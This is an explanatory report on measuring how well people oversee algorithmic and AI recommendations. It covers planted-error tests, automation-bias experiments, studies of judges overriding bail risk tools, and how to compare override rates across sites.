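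Some common measures show only whether people moved towards the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the *switch fraction*, which is how often people switch from their first answer to the AI's, and the *weight of advice*, which is how far they move towards it on a continuous scale. If an official first thinks a claimant should get €400, the software recommends €300 and the official settles on €325, the weight of advice is 75%. It would be the same whether the right amount was €300 or €400.

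Asking for a first view takes time, and Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions have no separate human stage before the system gives its output, and that people may cling to their first answer once they have committed to it. The alternative is to withhold the advice in some cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that physicians' first diagnosis matched a wrong AI suggestion in 29 of 51 simulated consultations (57%) when they saw the suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when the AI generated one but did not show it to them. Much of what looks like blind acceptance may therefore be a mistake that people and software both tend to make, although the samples were too small to rule out either no effect of seeing the suggestion or a large one.

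### Planted errors

Having a panel recheck every file is slow, and in some cases even the panel could not establish the right answer. In a planted-error test, testers avoid both problems by inserting outputs they know are wrong and recording whether reviewers catch them.

Anthropic published a large test of this kind in August 2026, involving people who approve commands in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, which described the work as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers caught it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% among testers who had already handled 50 or more requests.

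With this many testers, chance alone would move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. The decline is harder to interpret because each tester saw one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different stages, not the same people over time. Habit or fatigue is still the obvious explanation. There is also no figure for how often these testers rejected harmless commands, so the test can't distinguish those who failed to recognise the danger from those who were reluctant to interrupt the work.

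In ordinary use, people rejected 3% of single requests but 39% of whole plans, which suggests that they are more willing to object when they face fewer and larger decisions. But nobody knows how many of those requests and plans deserved rejection. Users may also reject a safe plan because they would rather have the program built another way.

The 13.6% figure has other weaknesses as a guide to ordinary work. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. Each person's result depended on a single item. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and used the result to argue for replacing most human approvals with an automated check. These weaknesses don't make the count wrong, but an independent team should repeat the test with people working on their own projects before anyone treats 13.6% as typical.

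### Where checking breaks down

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded in detail what reviewers did before they missed an error, which a detection rate does not show. They asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a defect that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which the checks did not reveal. The researchers told participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

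Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable outcome. In 65 cases they did something beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 this was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 40 cases they examined a risk connected with the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 and fixed it in 26. The other two fixes came by different routes, one of them from reading the code.

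A sensible check can still miss an error. In one task, the agent had to write code that added up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing the code with a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero, but a reviewer might reasonably test it with a cancelled charge and find nothing wrong. Similarly, an official in the benefits office could carefully verify a claimant's identity when the software had misread the claimant's income.

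In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Another experiment, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, found that clinicians, most of them nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Asking reviewers how carefully they check, or how much they trust the system, is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

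Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it, but some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect.

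### When the whole system deteriorates

The heart-sound trial described earlier tested a different kind of failure, in which the system gradually stopped working (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). The 48 participants, described in the paper as physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. Before starting, they all learned that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier validation. The researchers had edited its recommendations so that one was wrong in the first block, four in the second, five in the third and all ten in the last.

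The participants' 58% accuracy in the last block is therefore also their error detection rate. In the first block, the same participants made the opposite mistake and overrode correct recommendations. The AI was right in 90% of cases, but participants who saw its recommendations were right in only 81%. Each participant saw nine correct recommendations and one wrong one, so they must have overridden between about 10% and 21% of the correct ones, depending on how often they caught the error.

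Half of the participants gave their own classification before seeing the AI's. Their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks, which suggests that the recordings had not become harder and that these participants gave up correct answers when the AI contradicted them. Their confidence in their first answers still fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants questioned their own judgment instead of the AI's.

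This half also did worse once the AI failed completely. By contrast, researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. The experiments used different tasks, and the effect of the order may well depend on the task. An office that introduces a first-view rule should test whether the rule helps its own staff.

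Whether oversight succeeded in this trial depends on how success is defined. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, suggest comparing a system's performance with and without oversight. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight might count as successful if people working with the AI either do better than the AI alone or no worse than people alone. Requiring only one of these conditions seems too lenient. In the last three blocks, participants did better than a failing AI but worse than people without it, so they would have met the first condition even though the AI was making their diagnoses worse. An organisation that wants to justify having both a person and a system should require both conditions.

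Beyond its laboratory setting, the trial is limited because everyone completed the blocks in the same order. In the last block, the sound and picture of each heartbeat also came from different recordings. This mismatch was an extra clue that something was wrong, so it is unclear how much of the result came from it and how much from the AI's errors. A real malfunction might come and go, which could make it even harder to notice.

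### Designing a planted-error test

The choice of planted errors can determine the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed the silent defect in 75% of attempts at the easiest task but only 8% at the hardest, a difference the researchers had not noticed when they piloted the tasks. If the benefits office planted errors as easy and as hard as these, a test with equal numbers of each would give a detection rate of about 42%, while a test with four easy errors for every hard one would give about 62% with the same staff. The office should draw planted errors from mistakes the software has really made, such as refusals that appeals later reversed, and report the detection rate for each type. Appeals will over-represent mistakes that claimants can recognise and contest, so the office should also include some mistakes found in the panel's random rechecks.

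Reviewers who constantly meet errors will also learn to expect them. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammography experiment mentioned earlier, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with a higher error rate, in which three of six fictitious cases came with deliberately flawed advice. Such high rates let researchers learn a lot from few participants, but a benefits office whose software is wrong in 2% of cases would learn more about its ordinary work by planting errors rarely. It would then have to run the test for longer,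 because a detection rate based on a few planted cases is very imprecise.

The office also has to decide what to count. An error detection rate should include only people who saw the wrong output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The 22 who were offered error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on average, and the 22 who were offered advice containing planted errors scored 73.3%. Consulting the AI was optional, and only about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The gap between the scores therefore measures the harm done by making flawed advice available, not how often physicians detected the errors.

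Blinding keeps reviewers from knowing which cases are planted. Anthropic's testers knew that they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and one said that a failure had suggested there "might be a trap", which led to more careful checking in the second round. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of this increase, but a test that reveals its purpose can change the behavior it measures.

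The effect may not last. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since the second group had only six people. If it holds up, revealing planted errors to staff right afterwards would make them more attentive for only the next file or so, and an office that tested them then would overestimate how well they normally check.

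An employer can hardly hide a testing programme, and probably shouldn't try. It can tell staff that planted cases will appear without saying when, and keep individual results from managers who set pay or targets. If those managers saw the results, an official who feared punishment for missing a planted error would have a reason to override anything slightly odd. Their detection rate would rise, but so would their false override rate, and they would overturn correct decisions in real cases.

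Planted errors must not hurt anyone. Anthropic changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command did not run it. A benefits office could copy an old file, replace the names and block any letter or payment it triggers. The office should also stop officials from contacting a real claimant or employer about the copy, and remove the planted cases from its workload statistics. Altering the recommendation in a live case would be much riskier, because a real person might lose money if the official missed the error and the safeguard failed.

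### Whether the results carry over to real work

Most experiments on appropriate reliance have used people unlike the officials who review real decisions. In 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often crowd workers recruited online, and seven experiments used a simulated AI instead of a working one. It isn't obvious which way these differences bias the results. People who know that researchers are watching may check more carefully than usual. But a participant in *Looks Fine to Me* admitted to making less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes", and an official whose decision affects a family's rent might make more, though a heavy caseload could limit the time for each file.

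An office can make planted cases harder to recognise by putting them in the ordinary queue, with the usual screen and deadlines. It can then compare how long officials spend on planted and real cases of the same type. If they spend much longer on the planted ones, they have probably recognised them, and the detection rate probably overstates how often they catch errors in real cases. Similar times suggest that officials haven't recognised the planted cases, but don't prove it. Even a well-disguised test covers only mistakes that someone in the office already knows how to recognise, so a high detection rate is weak evidence that officials would catch kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet.

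## Judging overrides when the right answer is unknown

A panel can recheck a benefits claim because the claimant either qualified or did not on the day of the decision, but a bail file contains no such answer. Whether a judge was right to detain someone depends on what that person would have done if released, such as miss a court date, and detention prevents anyone from finding out. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Employers face it too, since they never see how rejected applicants would have performed.

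Suppose a tool advises a court to release 800 defendants and detain 200. The judge also releases 800, but not quite the same people.

| Tool's advice | Judge's decision | People | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Released | 700 | 70 (10%) |
| Release | Detained (override) | 100 | Unknown |
| Detain | Released (override) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Detain | Detained | 100 | Unknown |

The tool had already rated the people released against its advice as riskier than those released in line with it, so we would expect them to miss court more often even if the judge were excellent. In the known outcomes they missed court twice as often, but that alone does not show that the overrides were mistakes. The same pattern appears in real data, where it is also very weak evidence about the judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail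 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Defendants whom judges released against the tool's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or have a new arrest than those whom both judge and tool favoured releasing.

It is fairer to ask what would have happened if the court had followed the tool. The court would still have released 800 people, but it would have freed the 100 in the second row instead of the 100 in the third. The judge's overrides reduced missed court dates if more than 20 people in the second row would have missed theirs. The overrides prevented 20 missed dates on balance if 40 would have missed theirs, but added 15 if only 5 would have, and the court's records would be identical in both cases.

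One cautious response is to calculate the best and worst cases. When Angelova and colleagues assumed first that no detained defendant would have got into trouble if released, and then that all of them would, the share of judges who did worse than the tool ranged from 0% to 98%. Researchers need extra information about the missing outcomes to narrow that range.

### Two questions behind one rate

An override rate also does not separate whether the advice changed the person's decision from whether the person improved on the advice. As the benefits example showed, officials may reach the same conclusion as the software without its help, whether that conclusion is right or wrong.

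To learn whether staff improve on the advice, an office has to know what would have happened if everyone had followed it. Comparing decisions made with and without the advice may not show that.

### Near-random assignment of cases

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in one city from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges took turns in a court that sat day and night, so the judge a defendant met depended mainly on the time of arrest. Among people arrested at similar times, each judge should have received a similar mix of defendants. The judges overrode 12% of the tool's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

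The advice clearly influenced release decisions. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention, although defendants just above and below that score should have differed little in risk.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether the judges improved on the tool's advice by comparing each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the tool would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. The misconduct rate is the share of released defendants who missed court or had a new arrest. Holding the release rate fixed separates skill from leniency. A judge who ranks defendants by risk the same way the tool does, but wants to release more of them, will override it often and still match its misconduct rate at that level of release.

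The tool would have released some people whom the judges detained, and how those people would have behaved is unknown. The rota helps because some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, so outcomes for that group are nearly complete. Angelova and colleagues plotted the judges' release rates against their misconduct rates, fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. For all defendants together, this gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% if the court had released everyone. They repeated this at successive score cut-offs to estimate the misconduct rate under the tool at each release rate the judges used.

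An estimated 90% of the judges had higher misconduct rates than the tool would have had. On average, their decisions raised the rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 69% did worse than releasing defendants at random would have, though the standard error on that figure is 14 points. The remaining 10% of judges beat the tool. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90% figure in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

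The judges did worse than a lottery because the people they released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% expected across all defendants. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the rate, but it would have raised the number of people who committed misconduct. The judges released 83% of defendants, so about 13 of every 100 defendants committed misconduct, compared with nearly 15 if the court had released them all.

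A judge's override rate did not predict skill, which is the most important finding for anyone who counts overrides. Stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. For example, the weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted risk well. "Stronger" is a generous label because it covers every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the tool was below 90%.

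The estimates depend on how well the line holds beyond the data. A more flexible curve gave a misconduct rate for all defendants of 13.5% instead of 14.7%. Angelova and colleagues also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool, so the main finding does not seem to depend on the extrapolation.

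Many offices could not use this method. If managers give difficult files to senior staff, or officials pick their own, differences in results may reflect the files rather than the officials' judgment. An office with three officials has too few data points to fit a line reliably. Even with 62 judges, most individual estimates were too imprecise to grade a particular judge, so the method is better suited to evaluating an override policy than to deciding promotions.

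In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. An earlier draft covers 131 locations and estimates that testing lengthened the time workers stayed by about 15%. Managers could hire against the test's recommendation, but nobody can observe how the rejected applicants would have worked out. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared managers who faced similar pools of applicants, and found that those who appeared to overrule the test more often ended up with worse hires on average.

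A high override rate predicted worse results in these firms, but neither better nor worse results among the judges. The hiring comparison needs a stronger assumption because the firms did not assign applicants to managers by rota. If a branch had trouble attracting good candidates for reasons missing from the firm's data, its manager might have overruled the test more and hired worse people for the same reason. Length of stay is also only one measure of a good hire, and a manager might reasonably prefer an excellent worker who will leave after a year.

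### Showing the advice in only some cases

An office without a convenient rota can create a comparison by showing staff the advice in a random selection of cases. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, did this in the Dane County bail trial described earlier. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case, but gave the judge the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge could release the person on a signature bond (a promise to return) or require cash bail.

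The analysis covers 1,891 people at their first arrest in the study period. The following counts come from the trial.

| Decision and outcome | Judge did not see the score (943 cases) | Judge saw the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The judge issued 705 signature bonds in each group. The score raised agreement with the tool by about 5.6 percentage points (see the earlier section on counting), so it seems to have changed who had to pay bail in some cases without making the judge harsher or more lenient overall.

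It is harder to tell whether those changes were improvements. Imai and colleagues sort cases into three types. In *safe* cases, the defendant would not offend whatever the judge decided. In *preventable* cases, the defendant would offend only if released, and in *risky* cases, the defendant would offend either way. Useful advice should make the judge more lenient in safe cases and stricter in preventable ones.

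Nobody can tell which type a particular defendant is, so Imai and colleagues estimated the proportions from recorded facts such as age and criminal history. This works only if those facts capture everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. That is doubtful, because the judge also read a police account of the incident and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family. The researchers tested how sensitive their results were to such missing information. They found what they consider only suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with risky men.

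Ben-Michael and colleagues later found a way to avoid this assumption. They call a decision wrong if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then offends, or requires cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The second mistake is invisible in any single case, but randomisation reveals how its frequency changes. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. Each of them received either a signature bond, and so appears in the second row of the table, or unnecessary cash bail. Therefore:

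change in unnecessary cash bail = −(change in signature bonds with no new arrest)

The second row rises by about 0.7 percentage points when the judge sees the score, so unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by about 0.7 points. Signature bonds followed by a new arrest fell by about 1.1 points. The two kinds of wrong decision together fell by a little under 2 points, but in samples of this size, chance alone could shift the total by about 7 points in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjust for the defendants' characteristics, likewise find no significant improvement, and they find no clear sign that the judge overrode the tool correctly.

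This method assumes, among other things, that the score affects defendants only through the bail decision. That would be false if the score also led the judge to order monitoring. The method also assumes that printouts from earlier cases do not affect the judge's later decisions. The tool uses only nine factors, so a judge who saw hundreds of printouts might learn to estimate the score without one, and the trial would then understate the score's effect. To limit this problem, the researchers used only each person's first arrest.

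The trial also never let the tool decide alone, so only a range could be estimated for its performance, but Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. For new arrests, they find in the later version of the paper that the judge's unaided decisions are preferable if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by an arrest. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the facts the tool uses.

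These results seem to contradict those from the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges did worse than their tool. The two studies cover different places, tools and judges, and they also measure performance differently. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in 35% of the cases where the judge saw its advice, and the judge required it in 26% of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues count the tool's extra severity against it. Angelova and colleagues remove severity from the comparison by setting the tool's release rate to match each judge's. A tool that ranks defendants well but recommends too much detention could therefore pass the second test and fail the first, so an office should decide beforehand whether it is judging the ranking or the recommendations.

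The Dane County figures come from interim data on about 40% of the trial's cases. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), is a better source for the trial as a whole. The small effects in the interim data are in line with the 2026 review *Man and machine*, which reports that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

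More agreement with automated advice does not prove that decisions have improved. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual habits soon after the vote.

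### Accidental faults

System faults sometimes create unplanned experiments. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examines one at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

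The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen scores based on incomplete histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova calculated what the scores should have been. As noted earlier, workers tended to override wrong scores, and this held even when they needed a supervisor's approval. The workers could look up a family's records themselves and had heard the call, which probably helped them notice that something was missing.

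The fault resembled a planted-error test, but with real families and no risk that staff would suspect a test. Most of the errors were small, though, and ignoring a score of 9 that should have been 11 is only weak evidence that a worker can recognize a wrong score.

The method assumes that the fault affected cases for reasons unrelated to how workers would otherwise have handled them. This is uncertain, because zeros matter most for families with long records, and those families may also prompt more careful review. Some differences between the scores had a cause other than the fault. People's roles in a case can change as it develops, for example when staff identify a different adult as the perpetrator, so a score calculated later may use facts that nobody had during the call.

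Because a corrected score is still only a prediction, the study can show that workers' decisions moved towards what the tool would have advised if it had worked properly, but not that children were safer as a result. An office also can't produce a fault whenever it wants to study overrides, and others can learn from a fault only if the office is willing to admit the mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues praise the county for being open about its mistake.

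Faults can also reveal whether people scrutinise errors in one direction more than the other. The same paper describes research on errors in Maryland sentencing recommendations, where judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences but discount those that were mistakenly high. A single detection rate covering both kinds of error would have hidden this difference.

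### Blind re-review by experts

An office that has no rota, trial or convenient fault can fall back on a blind panel like the one in the benefits example. The panel should not see what happened after the decision either. Its sample should mix overrides with accepted outputs, because experts who saw only overrides would know that someone had disagreed with the tool in every case, and might look for reasons why.

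In a bail case, experts who review a judge's decision can only make another prediction. If they agree with the judge, the judge may have been right, or they may all share a mistaken belief, such as that having no telephone makes a defendant dangerous. Their agreement is a useful measure of whether the decision was defensible by professional standards, but it doesn't measure whether the decision prevented harm.

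The experts also see only the file. A call worker may have heard panic in a caller's voice, and a panel that reads a two-line summary could mark a sensible override as a mistake. Before trusting a panel, an office could test whether it predicts outcomes better than the tool does, using cases in which the judge released the defendant and the outcome is known. A panel that passes could still be wrong about detained people, who may differ in ways that led the judge to detain them.

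At least two experts should read each file independently, and the office should publish how often they disagreed. If the experts disagree with each other in 20% of cases, a 15% rate of disagreement between reviewers and the panel is no evidence of poor reviewing.

### Aims that the outcome leaves out

All these methods except re-review evaluate decisions using a recorded outcome or a score that predicts one, but a reviewer may have had a good reason to consider something else. Suppose a judge releases a mother with a 25% risk of missing court, because her children would otherwise go into care, and detains a man with a 20% risk. By the court's figures, the judge ranked the two defendants wrongly, but the judge may have estimated both risks perfectly and released the mother out of mercy.

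Angelova and colleagues reply that bail judges in the city they studied may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, and that officials tell them so explicitly. A judge who releases riskier people out of sympathy still falls short of the legal task, although the researchers accept that bad prediction would then not be the only explanation for the shortfall. This answers the objection for that court, but not for sentencing, where judges may legitimately weigh several aims, or for child welfare. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that child welfare call workers must consider resources, recent investigations and what the caller said, so they may trust a score and still have good reason not to follow it.

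The bail researchers also checked whether other aims could explain their results. They counted only missed court dates, then only new arrests, then only arrests for violence, and then weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. With those weights, 91% of judges did worse than the tool, almost the same as before. They repeated the analysis within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool.

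Judges who were less accurate than the tool do not seem to have made up for it by being fairer, either. About a third of all judges had smaller gaps than the tool between the release rates of white and non-white defendants with the same risk, but judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to have smaller gaps.

Some of the weaker judges' behaviour is hard to defend whatever their aim. After an unrelated defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, these judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate barely moved. In a survey about when they impose money bail, the weaker judges put much more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the stronger ones put more on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances.

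These checks make it unlikely that mercy explains most of the gap. They cannot rule it out in a particular case, because court databases do not record whether a defendant has a sick parent or a child who would go into care. A new arrest is also an imperfect measure of a new crime, because it depends partly on where police patrol. And the misconduct rate leaves out the harm detention does to the detained person. Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year and recover about $58 million in earnings and government benefits.

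An office can partly address this problem by listing the aims its reviewers may pursue and asking them to record which one applies when they override. If the rules allow overrides for hardship, the office should report these separately and ask a panel whether the hardship was real, instead of counting them as failed predictions. Reviewers must record their reason before the outcome is known, so that they can't cite hardship afterwards to excuse an override that turned out badly.

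## Why override rates from different places are hard to compare

Every override changes either a wrong output or a correct one, so an office's override rate depends on its software as well as its staff. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the error detection rate and *f* the false override rate. Caught errors then make up *e* × *h* of all outputs, and false overrides make up (1 − *e*) × *f*. Adding them gives:

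override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

In the benefits office from the earlier example (Site A), 15% of the recommended refusals were wrong. Officials caught half of these errors and overrode 2.9% of the correct refusals, so they overrode 10% in all. Site B has equally good officials but better software, which is wrong in only 3% of cases. Site C has the same software as Site B, but its officials catch only 20% of errors and override 9.7% of correct refusals.

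| Per 1,000 recommended refusals | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| Caught errors | 75 | 15 | 6 |
| False overrides | 25 | 29 | 94 |
| Override rate | 10% | 4.4% | 10% |
| Override precision | 75% | 34% | 6% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 100 | 44 | 118 |

Site B's officials review decisions exactly as well as Site A's, while Site C's raise the number of wrong decisions from 30 to 118. A ministry that took a high override rate as a sign of careful review would still rank Site C level with Site A and above Site B. Site B ends up with the fewest wrong decisions, although its officials introduce slightly more errors than they correct because the software makes so few.

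Outcome figures can be just as ambiguous. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which AI flags possible errors in US food benefits and people correct them. When people reviewed only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target if the AI detected 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, and 21 did if it detected all of them. Raising the reviewers' success at correcting flagged errors from 60% to 100% also increased the number from 17 to 21. Someone who saw only the increase could not tell whether the software or the staff had improved.

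Two systems with the same error rate may need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed humans to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### Local conditions

The mix of cases an office handles affects how often the software is wrong. An office with many self-employed claimants, whose income changes every month, will probably see more errors than an office whose claimants mostly live on pensions, even if both use the same software.

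The mix of cases can also change within one system. Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, gives the share of active cases at each risk level. Between 2015 and 2021, the lowest level fell from 68% of cases to 45%, the next level rose from 26% to 42%, and the three higher levels together rose from 6% to 13%. Suppose officers had always raised 3% of the lowest scores, 6% of the next and 10% of the rest. If the shares of active cases matched the tool's outputs, which is only roughly right, the override rate would have risen from 4.2% to 5.2% without any change in how officers worked.

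The boundaries between risk levels partly determine how many scores reviewers will want to change. In an earlier version of VioGén, the developers set the lowest boundary so that the tool would miss few women in danger, but they also wanted the number of cases at each level to fit the resources available for protection. A country with more police officers could use the same questionnaire but set lower boundaries, so its officers would have fewer scores to raise.

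Thresholds also affect what counts as an error. RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalan prisons, estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, among other things. A 2014 official report, cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, reported that the tool had rated 77% of reoffenders as medium or high risk. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), a later audit, counted only a high rating as a correct warning and found that the full version of the tool identified 28% of violent reoffenders. The two figures also cover different data and versions of the tool. Even with identical software, though, a site that treats "medium" as a warning will report far fewer missed reoffenders than one that does not.

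Workload probably reduces overrides, because busy officials have less time to look for reasons to disagree. Eticas cites research suggesting that Spanish police relied more on VioGén's scores when the pandemic added to their work. In 2014, when Poland introduced its profiling tool for unemployed people, each career counsellor in a labour office had an average of 863 clients, according to OECD's *Capacity assessment of the public employment services*. A counsellor who spent 1,600 hours a year only on clients would have had less than two hours for each. By 2022, after the tool had been dropped, the average had fallen to 575. If Poland brought back the same tool today, staff might override it more often simply because they had more time.

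Staff may also face consequences for disagreeing. Polish clerks feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned their decision, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Even without a formal penalty, officials who override will look slow if a manager counts cases closed per day and an override takes 20 minutes longer than an acceptance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore argues that reviewers have real authority only if overriding under such a target does not harm their careers.

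A rule that a supervisor must approve each override also lowers the rate, but decisions may get better or worse. They improve if supervisors mostly stop false overrides, and get worse if the extra paperwork discourages officials from correcting errors.

The law may forbid some overrides. Spanish officers can raise a VioGén score but not lower it. If half of the wrong scores were too high, even perfect officers would have an error detection rate of only 50%. HIIG, a German research institute, notes that Poland's rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

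Incomplete logs also distort the rate, and cases can be missing because the tool never assessed them. Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* reports on a study which found that four in five Catalan prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment. These cases had no assessment to override, so they cannot appear in an override rate, however serious the omission was.

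### Adjusting for case mix

Sites can remove some of these differences by publishing a separate override rate for each type of case, which is called *stratified reporting*. For example, two benefits offices, North and South, could each sort their recommended refusals into simple and complex claims and publish a rate for each group.

| | North: cases | North: overrides | South: cases | South: overrides |
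|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 800 | 16 (2%) | 300 | 3 (1%) |
| Complex claims | 200 | 40 (20%) | 700 | 105 (15%) |
| All claims | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) | 1,000 | 108 (10.8%) |

South's overall override rate is nearly twice North's, but North's officials override a larger share of both simple and complex claims. South's overall rate is higher only because it handles proportionally more complex claims, which officials override more often.

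*Direct standardisation* turns the separate rates into one figure by applying them to a mix of cases that both offices share:

standardised rate = (share of simple claims × rate for simple claims) + (share of complex claims × rate for complex claims)

If the shared mix is half simple and half complex claims, North's standardised rate is 11% and South's is 8%. If the mix is 90% simple, the rates are 3.8% and 2.4%. North's standardised rate is higher with any mix because North has the higher rate for both types. If North had a higher rate for simple claims but a lower rate for complex ones, the choice of mix could determine which office had the higher standardised rate. Sites should therefore agree on the mix before they see the results, and also publish the separate rates for each type of claim.

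The two American bail studies described earlier show how much the mix of recommendations can affect override rates. The Dane County judge departed from 24.5% of the tool's recommendations, while judges in the mid-Atlantic city departed from 18%. But the Dane County tool recommended the stricter option in 35% of cases, and the city's published rates imply that its tool did so in only about 14%. Judges in both places rejected strict recommendations far more often than lenient ones (48% versus 11% in Dane County, 54% versus 12% in the city). If the Dane County judge had rejected each type of recommendation at the same rate but received the city's mix, the overall override rate would have been about 17%, slightly below the city's, so the difference in mix accounts for the entire gap.

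Even this comparison is rough, because the stricter option was cash bail in Dane County and detention in the city, and the Dane County data cover only one judge. Standardisation cannot correct for such differences in definition, restore overrides missing from a log, or adjust for facts nobody recorded, such as a claimant's poor command of the language. It can also mislead if cases are grouped by the tool's own risk levels and each site sets its own boundaries, because "medium risk" would then describe different kinds of people at different sites.

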